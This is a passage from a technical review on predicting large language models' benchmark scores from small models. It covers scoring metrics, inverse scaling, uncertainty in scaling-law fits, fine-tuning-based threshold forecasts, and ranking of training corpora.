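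The log-likelihood of the right option depends only on the probability the model gives that option, but the later steps also depend on the probabilities of the wrong ones. On a question with four options, for example, a model answers correctly if it gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.2 each. If it instead gives one wrong option all of the remaining 0.6, it answers incorrectly, though its loss on the right answer is the same. Two models could therefore have equal task loss on every question of a test while one scores 100% and the other 0%.

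The researchers tested models from five families on twelve benchmarks and calculated how strongly each version of the score correlated with training compute on each question. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When the right answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the four options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the share was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost correlation. This weakens the advice in Schaeffer's 2023 paper to use continuous metrics for forecasting, at least for metrics that compare the options with one another.

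As in Wei's LaMDA results, larger models tended to give higher probabilities to the wrong options as well as the right one. But at any given probability for the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because opposite shifts in probability between wrong options don't necessarily cancel. Such a shift changes accuracy only if a wrong option overtakes the right one or drops below it.

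Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every answer option of every question, but they didn't test whether such trends extrapolate. The model-ladder study tried something simpler. It replaced task loss, which is measured on the right answers alone, with a loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. This reduced the prediction error on some tests, but on MMLU the error rose from about 1% of the actual score to between 18% and 20%.

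The two results are compatible. Within one recipe, the average relation between task loss and accuracy can be stable even when results on individual questions are erratic, so a forecaster who needs only the average can use it. But this stability is an observation about a particular test and model family, and the loss does not guarantee that it will continue at larger scales.

### When easy and hard questions cancel out

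A flat average may also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo tested 56 public models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They judged difficulty by how well models below the threshold, which they placed at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, did on each question. Their metric was a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

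Scores on the easiest questions rose with compute, then fell, then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell before they rose. Below the threshold, these trends roughly offset each other, so the average stayed flat. The average began to climb at about the point where scores on the easy questions began rising again. Five tasks from BIG-Bench showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

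Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold. It splits the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group and another to the hard group. It then extends both curves, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the same small models. On MMLU, this method predicted a rise that an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On an arithmetic test, the S-shaped curve also gave a reasonable forecast but did not predict the acceleration.

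If the method predicted scores before the larger models were tested, it would be strong evidence that results at the floor can contain a usable trend. The published evidence is weaker because Wu and Lo set each threshold by eye, from plots that included the larger models, so they knew where the rise began when they decided which models to leave out. The forecasts also depend on the polynomial's degree and the cutoff. A polynomial of degree 5 for the easy group worked but one of degree 7 did not, and lowering the MMLU cutoff to 2 × 10^22 FLOP spoiled the forecast even at degree 5. Polynomials often swing widely outside the range of the data, so correct forecasts on three tests could be partly luck.

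The pattern might partly reflect how the questions were sorted. Models below the threshold barely beat guessing on MMLU, so an "easy" question may just be one whose correct letter small models happened to favour. As larger models lose that bias, their scores on those questions would fall without any loss of knowledge. Wu and Lo instead attribute the pattern to double descent, a known effect in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

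The cancellation doesn't explain every trend either. Scores on ARC, HellaSwag and a third test improved steadily with compute, and these tests showed no such opposite movements. When Wu and Lo used the right option's raw probability instead of its share, the declines disappeared on two of their three main tests. Scores on those two tests had fallen because probability moved to wrong options, as in Schaeffer's analysis.

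### Scores that fall before they rise

The early decline on hard questions is an example of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected tasks of this kind, including NeQA, which negates ordinary science questions. Scores start near chance and fall as models grow, because somewhat larger models begin to answer as if the negation weren't there.

In some cases the decline reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) described these U-shaped curves and suggested that the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that looks like the real one. The smallest models can do neither task, middle-sized ones do the distractor, and the largest do the real one. Wu and Lo found an example in MMLU, a question about which way heat doesn't flow. Small models gave their lowest average probability to the correct option, and a higher probability to the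 option that would have been correct without "doesn't".

The standard formulas, Krajewski's power law and the S-shaped curve, can each only rise or only fall, so neither can fit scores that fall and then rise. A developer whose three models score 25%, 20% and 14% would extrapolate to a very low score for a large model, but the three models may have learned enough to be misled. Scores well below chance are more informative than scores at chance because they show that the models respond to the content of the questions or the format of the answers. The wrong options the models choose may indicate which of the two it is.

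### Why errors grow with distance

Even a formula with the right shape becomes unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law for pretraining loss several times. Each fit used a different sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed closely near those sizes but diverged at much larger ones.

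They traced the divergence to the irreducible loss, E, which remains however large the model gets. In small models E is only part of the total loss, and the fit has to separate it from terms that are still shrinking. Over a short range, a slightly higher E with a faster decline looks almost the same as a lower E with a slower decline. At large scales the shrinking terms nearly vanish, so the forecast depends mostly on E. According to the paper, estimates of E aren't reliable until the curve has begun to level off.

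The worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the measured loss of the 1-billion-parameter model is off by 0.01 in either direction, and the other two losses stay the same. Refitting the formula gives:

| Measured loss at 1 billion | Fitted E | Predicted loss at 3 billion | Predicted loss at 100 billion | Predicted score on test A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 82% |
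| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 77% |
| 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 71% |

At 3 billion parameters the predictions differ by 0.05, and at 100 billion by about 0.15. The last column keeps the original S-shaped curve, so it includes only the error from the first step. Even with no other errors, a 1% error in a single measurement turns a forecast of 77% into a range of 11 points.

Testing more model sizes and repeating runs would narrow this range, but the prediction could still be wrong if the trend itself changes, for example if a new circuit takes over or the score reverses direction. The error bars from a fit don't include this kind of error because they are calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct.

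### Forecasts made before the large run

The disagreement continues partly because most of the evidence is retrospective. Krajewski's, Bhagia's, and Wu and Lo's teams all kept their larger models out of the fit, which is a real test of a formula. But they already had the results on those models when they compared formulas, intermediate measures and cutoffs, and a method that looks best after such a comparison may do worse on the next model. None of the three studies gives a tested margin of error for its forecasts.

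Forecasts registered before the large training run would be better evidence. Marin's forecast for the Delphi family shows that a developer can do this for loss. For benchmark scores, the forecaster would have to publish the list of tests, the scoring format, the formula, the rule for excluding runs and a predicted range for each score. The list should include tests on which all the small models score at chance, because the three views disagree about those. Comparing the method's forecasts with a simple alternative, such as predicting that scores stay at chance, would show whether the method is more accurate.

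Each view implies a different pattern of forecast errors. If scoring rules create most thresholds, forecasts based on continuous metrics or very long tests should succeed even on benchmarks where small models' ordinary scores are at chance or zero. If abilities appear at a certain scale, these forecasts should fail on such benchmarks, while forecasts of pretraining loss remain accurate. If luck matters most, scores from repeated large training runs should scatter around the forecast, and the average of several should be closer to it than a typical single score.

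One large run wouldn't be enough to show whether a forecasting method is reliable. Its scores on different tests all depend on the same pretraining loss and the same seed, so the forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together. Researchers would need to register forecasts in advance for several model families and check them at more than one held-out scale to learn how far ahead a method works and whether its 90% ranges contain the result nine times out of ten.

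## Does failure by small models show that a task cannot be solved?

If every small model fails a task, a developer who can't forecast a large model's score might still conclude that models of this kind can't do the task or would need a change of method. Researchers at OpenAI suspected this about GPT-3 and Word in Context, a test of word meanings. A later model passed the test without the change they had in mind.

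### GPT-3 and Word in Context

Each question in the Word in Context benchmark gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word means the same in both. For "She sat on the bank of the river" and "The bank raised its fees", the answer is no. Guessing scores 50%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that it did little better, even with several solved examples in the prompt.

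One possible explanation given in the paper is that GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word can't draw on anything that comes later. A bidirectional model uses the words on both sides, which might help when a task requires comparing two sentences. The OpenAI team suggested training a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

Google's PaLM also processed text from left to right, yet according to Wei and colleagues, it scored above chance on Word in Context once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Reading from left to right therefore had not made the task impossible. A bidirectional model might have succeeded with less compute, so OpenAI's suggestion could still have been useful.

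*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives scores for another very large left-to-right model, alongside GPT-3 and a smaller system that its developers had trained on the task:

| Model | No solved examples | One example | Several examples | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 48.6% | 51.3% | 58.5% | – |
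| T5 + UDG | – | – | – | 77.9% |

These scores complicate the claim that GPT-3 was at chance. The benchmark's development set has 638 questions, so the standard error at chance is about 2 points, and 55.3% is more than two standard errors above 50%. But Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3's advantage disappeared on the separate test set and didn't seem to come from scale. GPT-3's score of zero without examples can't come from guessing, which would earn about 50%, and almost certainly reflects a problem with the answer format or the scoring.

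The T5 result shows that a language model could learn the task. Parameter count doesn't fully explain PaLM's success, because Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, still scored at chance with one example.

GPT-3 may even have been able to do the task with a different prompt. HyperWrite's *word in context*, a company blog post, claims that one of its engineers got GPT-3 to do it by adding a step for thinking the question through. Nobody appears to have checked this independently, but it is plausible because writing out intermediate steps helped large models on other tasks.

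### Fourteen tasks that needed no extra compute

A developer whose model fails at a task may not need a bigger one, though Word in Context might suggest otherwise. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion scored above it. The PaLM model had less than half the parameters of either and used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA.

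| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Result on the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Near chance |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | Near chance |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Above chance |

The tasks include logic-grid puzzles, reading comprehension from a graduate admissions exam, spotting anachronisms and answering questions in Persian. Size alone can't explain why larger models failed at them, because a smaller model trained with no more compute did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text was better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into digits may also have helped PaLM. They didn't test these explanations separately because that would have required training several very large models.

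The Persian task shows that the obstacles can combine. Models needed both PaLM's training text and at least 62 billion parameters to answer the questions. A developer who tested only a small model with the right text, or only a large model with the wrong text, would have seen it fail and could easily have misidentified the cause.

### How much one failure should change an estimate

The value of a small model's failure as evidence depends on how likely that failure would be if the large model could do the task. Let p be the estimated probability, before any test, that the large model can do it. Let f be the probability that the small model fails even though the large one can succeed. If we assume that the small model always fails when the large one can't do the task, Bayes' rule gives the probability of success after the small model has failed:

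p × f / (p × f + 1 − p)

Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 60%. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Chance that the small model fails even if the large one can succeed | Estimate after the failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 20% | 23% |

Let f be the chance that the small model would fail even if the task can be solved. If f is 80%, the failure barely changes the developer's estimate of whether the task can be solved, because the developer expected the small model to fail anyway, but if f is 20%, the failure is strong evidence that it cannot. All three explanations of thresholds imply that f can be high.

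Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure only if they are at least partly independent. Each failure multiplies the odds that the large model can do the task by the chance of seeing that failure if it can, given the earlier failures. A 60% estimate is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a failure with f at 80% reduces them to 1.2 to 1. If a 1-billion-parameter model has failed, a 100-million-parameter model would almost certainly fail too, so testing it leaves the odds close to 1.2 to 1. For the same reason, the developer's three scores of 25% are only slightly stronger evidence than one. If a new check that would have worked half the time, such as fine-tuning the model on similar questions, also fails, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 38%.

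BIG-Bench provides a rough historical comparison. Before PaLM, every model in Wei's survey had scored near chance on 87 tasks. A PaLM model beat chance on 42 of them (48%), while scores on the other 45 stayed flat. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model already beat chance on 14 of the 42. The 48% figure is only a guide, because the sorting was subjective and scoring above chance is far from solving a task. But it takes into account the tasks that stayed flat as well as the ones that rose, which makes it fairer evidence than a famous case like Word in Context.

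### Other causes of a floor score

An evaluator has to consider other explanations for a low score before concluding that a model can't do a task. A common one is weak elicitation, meaning that the prompts, fine-tuning, tools or number of attempts failed to bring out what the model can do.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar answer format | Score the same questions in cloze form, or give the model very easy questions in the original format |
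| Weak elicitation | Add solved examples, let the model write out its steps, or fine-tune it on similar questions |
| Too few questions or attempts | Calculate the highest success rate that fits the result, which is about 3/n after n failures on an open-ended test |
| Faulty questions | Ask experts to solve a sample without seeing the answer key |
| Missing knowledge | Put the necessary facts in the prompt, or test a similar model whose training text contains them |
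| Real incapacity | Train the model on plenty of examples of the task, with several seeds and learning rates, and see whether it still fails |

The last check is the most expensive, and it depends on the others. If a model fails after extensive training, the cause might still be an answer key with many errors.

The choice of questions can also put one model at a disadvantage. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, uses questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 models. No GPT-3 model scored above chance, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance on a multiple-choice version of the test. GPT-3's low scores were therefore partly due to the choice of questions and would be poor evidence about other models.

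Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much the answer format matters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing training text by its effect on benchmarks. With cloze scoring, newer and older models trained with equal compute scored about the same on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points respectively.

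In the reverse comparison, newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU when models answered by letter, but by less than 1 point with cloze scoring. The older models apparently contained about as much knowledge but were worse at answering by letter.

### Forecasting a threshold by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can compensate for both an unfamiliar format and weak prompting. It may also show how close a failing model is to success. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took checkpoints saved throughout the training of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, a test of whether models can recognize grammatical sentences.

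The fine-tuned models still had a threshold, but weaker models could cross it, and more fine-tuning data lowered it further. On MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning shifted models of different sizes by the same amount if their pretraining loss was equal. This extends Du and colleagues' finding about loss to fine-tuned models.

Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat down to a threshold loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

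score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor, and A is the slope of the rise. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fine-tuned models' scores. To forecast the threshold for a model that gets only a prompt, the researchers set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

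In a hypothetical example, k is 0.1, α is 1, C is 1.9 and logarithms are natural. The developer's three small models have losses of 3.44, 2.91 and 2.53, and the large model has a predicted loss of 1.96.

| Examples | Threshold loss | Models past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 for fine-tuning | 2.98 | 300 million, 1 billion and 100 billion |
| 5,000 for fine-tuning | 2.75 | 1 billion and 100 billion |
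| 500 for fine-tuning | 2.52 | 100 billion |
| 5 in the prompt | 2.06 | 100 billion |

All three small models would score at chance when prompted, but fine-tuning would show that two of them can learn the task. The fitted curve would then predict that the large model succeeds.

The forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If α is 2 instead of 1, k and C can be chosen to give the same thresholds at 5,000 and 50,000 examples, but the forecast for five examples in a prompt rises from 2.06 to 2.39. The two curves differ by less than 0.06 at 500 examples, so a developer needs accurate results from small amounts of fine-tuning data to tell them apart. Snell and colleagues also found that such results were often important. They are the hardest results to get from weak models, which are less likely to score above the floor when they receive less data.

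To test the method, the researchers fitted it to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and compared its forecasts with the thresholds observed when larger models were included. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the actual threshold loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far in advance the method could forecast a threshold. The table compares the training compute of the first model past the threshold with that of the strongest model in the earliest successful fit.

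| Test | Compute multiple |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

This is some of the best evidence that models that score at the floor can still provide information about larger ones. But the forecasts were short-range, and the standard for success was loose. By the earlier loss formula, a difference of 0.1 near a loss of 2.2 corresponds to four or five times the compute, which is about the range of the longest forecast. Many of the errors were well under 0.1, though on GSM8K one of the shorter forecasts narrowly failed while a longer one succeeded.

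Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder set of tasks, the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. When prompted, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning again moved the threshold, and the team estimated from the fit that the threshold for prompted models is about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this estimate. They also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something a model has already learned or speeds up the learning of something new.

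If a model passes after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, it can learn the task from that many examples. But it may not have been able to do the task before, so the result is stronger evidence against a permanent limit than for a hidden ability.

### Thresholds that fade with practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same shift across many model families. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned them all on the same data, and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, so the models practised the type of task without seeing the MMLU questions. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems.

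Before fine-tuning, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with equal compute. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to about half a point on both benchmarks because the older models improved far more. Some of the older models went from chance to well above it.

They then saved checkpoints during fine-tuning to see how the MMLU threshold moved in the older models:

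| Practice questions | Threshold (FLOP of pretraining compute) | Fit of a straight line to score against log compute (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

The threshold fell about 23-fold, and the scores came much closer to a straight line. But the sharp rise remained when the researchers used the Brier score, a continuous metric, to score MMLU without fine-tuning.

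Before fine-tuning, all the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, so a developer could reasonably have doubted that a larger one would do better. After fine-tuning, the family followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Much of the apparent failure had come from a lack of preparation for the test.

On MMLU, the practice probably taught the models mostly how to answer multiple-choice questions. The cloze results support this, since they show little difference in knowledge between older and newer models. The GSM8K results are harder to interpret, because the maths data contained about 200 million tokens, enough that the models may have learned new mathematical skills.

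Even after practice on 64,000 questions, the threshold was still 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, almost five times the compute used to train the developer's 1-billion-parameter model. If the developer's test behaves like MMLU, all three small models could still score at chance after the same practice, while a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could score well without any practice.

### Which models still fail after training

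Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later tried the approach on more tasks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models from six families on each of 24 benchmarks, including Word in Context. They used each benchmark's own training questions and chose the best of three learning rates. They then ranked the models on every benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

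| Comparison | Average τ without fine-tuning | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Word in Context against the other benchmarks | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Pythia models, all benchmarks | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Fine-tuning all the models brought their ranking on Word in Context much closer to their rankings on other tests, so their scores without fine-tuning didn't measure a fixed limit on what they could learn. Those scores seem to have depended heavily on how well each model's earlier training had happened to prepare it for the task.

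Among models without instruction tuning, rankings by pretraining loss (error on new text before fine-tuning) also agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. A model that scores at chance on a task may therefore still have a loss that indicates how well it would do after training, at least compared with other models.

The results overstate how often training helps, because the researchers selected benchmarks where it usually helped. They dropped five benchmarks, including the medical test MedQA and the logic test LogiQA, because more than 20% of the models didn't improve after fine-tuning. Most of the models that didn't improve had fewer than 500 million parameters. The researchers also left out seven tests with written answers, which were expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models. On the 24 tests they kept, a few small models still stayed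 near chance after training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity.

These discarded cases are some of the better evidence that small models can't do certain tasks. If a model has been fine-tuned on a task and still does no better than guessing, the prompt is unlikely to be the reason. But the failures were concentrated in the smallest models, so they are evidence only about models of that size. The fine-tuning also changed only a small set of added weights, and some of the models that failed might have succeeded if all their weights had been trained.

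### Recent failures by frontier models

The same caution applies to the strongest models of a given period. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark launched in March, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

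Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, rose even further. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model scored about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't fully comparable because the research organisation Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems. Errors in the questions may therefore have caused some of the early failures.

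The rises in score show that a near-zero result, even from the best model available, was poor evidence that the tasks would stay out of reach for long. These models come from different companies and differ in training methods as well as scale, so more compute alone might not have been enough.

### When failure is good evidence

Successes like these get more attention than tasks on which models fail year after year, so a list of famous breakthroughs exaggerates how often failure is temporary. Besides the 45 flat tasks, Wei's survey lists 27 on which models did better than chance but didn't improve with scale, and five on which they got worse as they grew (inverse scaling).

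Some of the flat tasks had an identifiable obstacle. Eight of the 13 tasks labelled visual reasoning were flat, and the models were built to process text. Other groups with many flat tasks required long inputs, computer code or several steps. Wei and colleagues accept that tasks very different from anything in the training data may never become possible through scaling alone, and that an ability may appear and then stop improving before it reaches a useful level.

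Even a plausible obstacle can turn out to be temporary. One of the tasks with flat scores was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 results. This shows that language models can do the task, though the 2022 recipe might still have kept failing with more compute, since later models also had better training methods.

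Failure is stronger evidence when it persists across checks that would probably have exposed a hidden ability. Suppose the developer's models stay at chance in both lettered and cloze formats, with and without written steps, after fine-tuning and across several seeds. Suppose also that the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options doesn't widen from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Each result rules out some explanations that the original scores left open. Together they would justify lowering the estimate for a somewhat larger model, such as one with 3 billion parameters, but by much less for one with 100 billion, because a threshold could still lie between those two sizes.

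To justify a negative claim, a developer needs to state which models were tested, how much they were trained, the answer format and the elicitation method, and give an upper limit on the success rate. If the developer's largest model gets 50 of 200 questions right, its true rate is probably no higher than about 31%. The developer could then write, "With our current recipe, models of up to 1 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP show no sign of doing this task, in either answer format or after fine-tuning on 5,000 similar questions." This claim does not extend to a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute.

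A developer needs evidence about the cause of a failure before saying that scaling won't help and a new method is necessary. For GPT-3's result on Word in Context, OpenAI would have had to train left-to-right and bidirectional models of several sizes on the same text and give both the same practice on the task. If only the bidirectional models improved, and the left-to-right models' scores on a continuous metric stayed flat as the models grew, OpenAI would have had good reason to blame the architecture. OpenAI could not tell from GPT-3's score alone whether the cause was the architecture, too little training compute, unsuitable training text or a poor prompt.

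## Do small models rank training choices correctly?

A developer choosing between two mixtures of training text only needs to know which one will produce the higher-scoring large model. Comparing small models can often show this, even when their results can't predict the large model's score. In the largest public test, comparing 150-million-parameter models identified the better of two corpora for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. There is much less evidence about larger target models.

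### When the order carries over and when it doesn't

In the earlier worked prediction, the small models all scored 25% on test B, and three different curves predicting accuracy from task loss fitted their results equally well. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model would have a task loss of 0.64 with mixture X and 0.70 with mixture Y.

| Midpoint of the curve | Score with X | Score with Y |
|---|---|---|
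| 0.7 | 82% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 26% |

The developer doesn't know which row is right and so can't predict the score, but X scores higher in every row. The developer can therefore predict the ranking without knowing the curve from loss to score, provided that both mixtures share that curve and X keeps its lower loss up to the large model's size.

The first condition fails if the loss curves cross. Suppose the losses follow these formulas instead:

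X: 0.58 + 0.70 × (N/100 million)^(−0.25)

Y: 0.50 + 0.90 × (N/100 million)^(−0.25)

| Parameters | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.28 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 300 million | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| 100 billion | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |

X leads at every size the developer can test, but the curves cross at about 4 billion parameters and Y is better at 100 billion. X's shrinking lead suggests that Y may overtake it but doesn't prove it, because in the earlier example an error of 0.01 in one measurement moved the predicted loss at 100 billion parameters by about 0.07, which is more than the gap between X and Y at that size.

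When small models score near chance, ranking them by score is mostly noise. Suppose the true success rates of two small models on the 200-question test are 26% with X and 25% with Y. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so X comes out ahead only about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 10,000 questions, and differences between seeds could still reverse it. If both models are exactly at chance, a longer test doesn't help.

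### How often small models pick the better corpus

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often such rankings are right. They trained models on 25 corpora, which differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. For each corpus they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, making 1,050 models. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, about five times the usual compute-optimal ratio.

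The researchers ranked the corpora by the scores of the 1-billion-parameter target models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using cloze scoring and averaging over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of corpora that the small models' scores put in the same order as the target models' scores. Random guessing would get 50%. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means about 60 pairs are in the wrong order.

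Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, using roughly 2% of the compute of the target runs. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on the small models. Some of the errors may come from noise in the target scores. The standard deviation between seeds was as much as 2 points for a single corpus, which would give the difference between two three-seed averages a standard error of about 1.6 points. No method could reliably rank corpora whose target scores differ by less than that.

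The benchmark made a large difference:

| Benchmark | Rankings by small models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Informative with about 100,000 times less compute than the target |
| MMLU | Informative with much less compute than HellaSwag needs |
| HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SocialIQA | Uninformative at first, then steadily better above some level of compute |
| BoolQ | Close to guessing until the ranking uses unfinished runs of the target models themselves |

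Decision accuracy can therefore have its own threshold. On BoolQ, the problem may lie with the large target models, since this was the only benchmark where the models' scores were trivial. If the large models also score at the floor, there is no real ranking for the small ones to predict.

Continuous metrics helped most at the smallest scales. On five of the ten benchmarks, the average probability of the right answer and the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, both ranked corpora better than accuracy did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that total probability works because a model that assigns high probability even to the wrong options has probably been trained on text about the subject. Metrics that penalize probability on wrong options behaved much like accuracy. Closer to the target's compute, accuracy tended to overtake the raw probabilities, so the best metric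 for a 10-million-parameter model may not suit a 500-million-parameter model.

With these metrics, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, using 0.01% of the target's compute. The programming results matter most for thresholds, because small models' accuracy on these tests gave almost no information about which corpus was better, while the probabilities they assigned to correct programs helped identify it. On two maths tests, including GSM8K, the change of metric didn't help unless the researchers also ranked the target models by probability. A likely reason is that the targets rarely solved the problems, since even Madaan's 7-billion-parameter models seldom did.

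Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a trend for each corpus, including versions of the two-step method and a direct fit from compute to accuracy. None led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. Unlike a single-size ranking, fitted trends can predict that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size. The fitted trends crossed often, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. The single-size ranking was highly accurate, which suggests that few crossings changed the winner within this range of sizes.

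### Scoring small models on expert solutions

A model with 4 million parameters can't solve a science question, but we can measure how well it predicts each token of a worked solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this approach to rank the DataDecide corpora, with solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B. They combined ten measures of how well a model predicts each token with eight ways of weighting the tokens to make 80 metrics.

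The best metric for this task was top-5 accuracy weighted by frequency:

score = Σ f(t) × h(t) / Σ f(t)

Here f(t) is how often the expert's token at position t occurs across all the solutions, and h(t) is 1 if that token is among the model's five most probable guesses and 0 otherwise. Common words therefore count for far more than technical terms. That may suit tiny models, which have little chance of predicting rare words. When the same team ranked much stronger models on hard reasoning tests, the best single metric gave more weight to rare tokens.

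The rankings of the 25 corpora came from models with 4 to 90 million parameters, and the target was again the average benchmark accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models. The best metric reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy took more than a tenth of the larger models' compute to do as well. The claim that the method needs about 10,000 times less compute comes from this comparison.

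The 10,000-fold figure compares the new metric only with accuracy, a weak baseline. DataDecide had already shown that answer probabilities work much better than accuracy at small scale on several benchmarks. The new metric also beat a more competitive method, rBridge, at nearly every compute budget. rBridge weights a small model's loss on an expert's solution by the expert's token probabilities.

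The researchers also picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing how each one ranked these corpora. If all 80 were random and independent, the best would reach about 67% on 25 corpora. Selection alone can't explain the 85% result, but it could explain part of the lead over other methods. A fairer test would fix the metric in advance and apply it to new corpora. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown the method can choose training text for reasoning tasks, because no comparable set of models exists for those.

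### One training configuration for every corpus

DataDecide used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size, whereas a developer would normally tune a large model's settings to its corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore argue that the best corpus is the one that performs best with settings tuned to it, and that comparing corpora under fixed settings can lead to the wrong choice.

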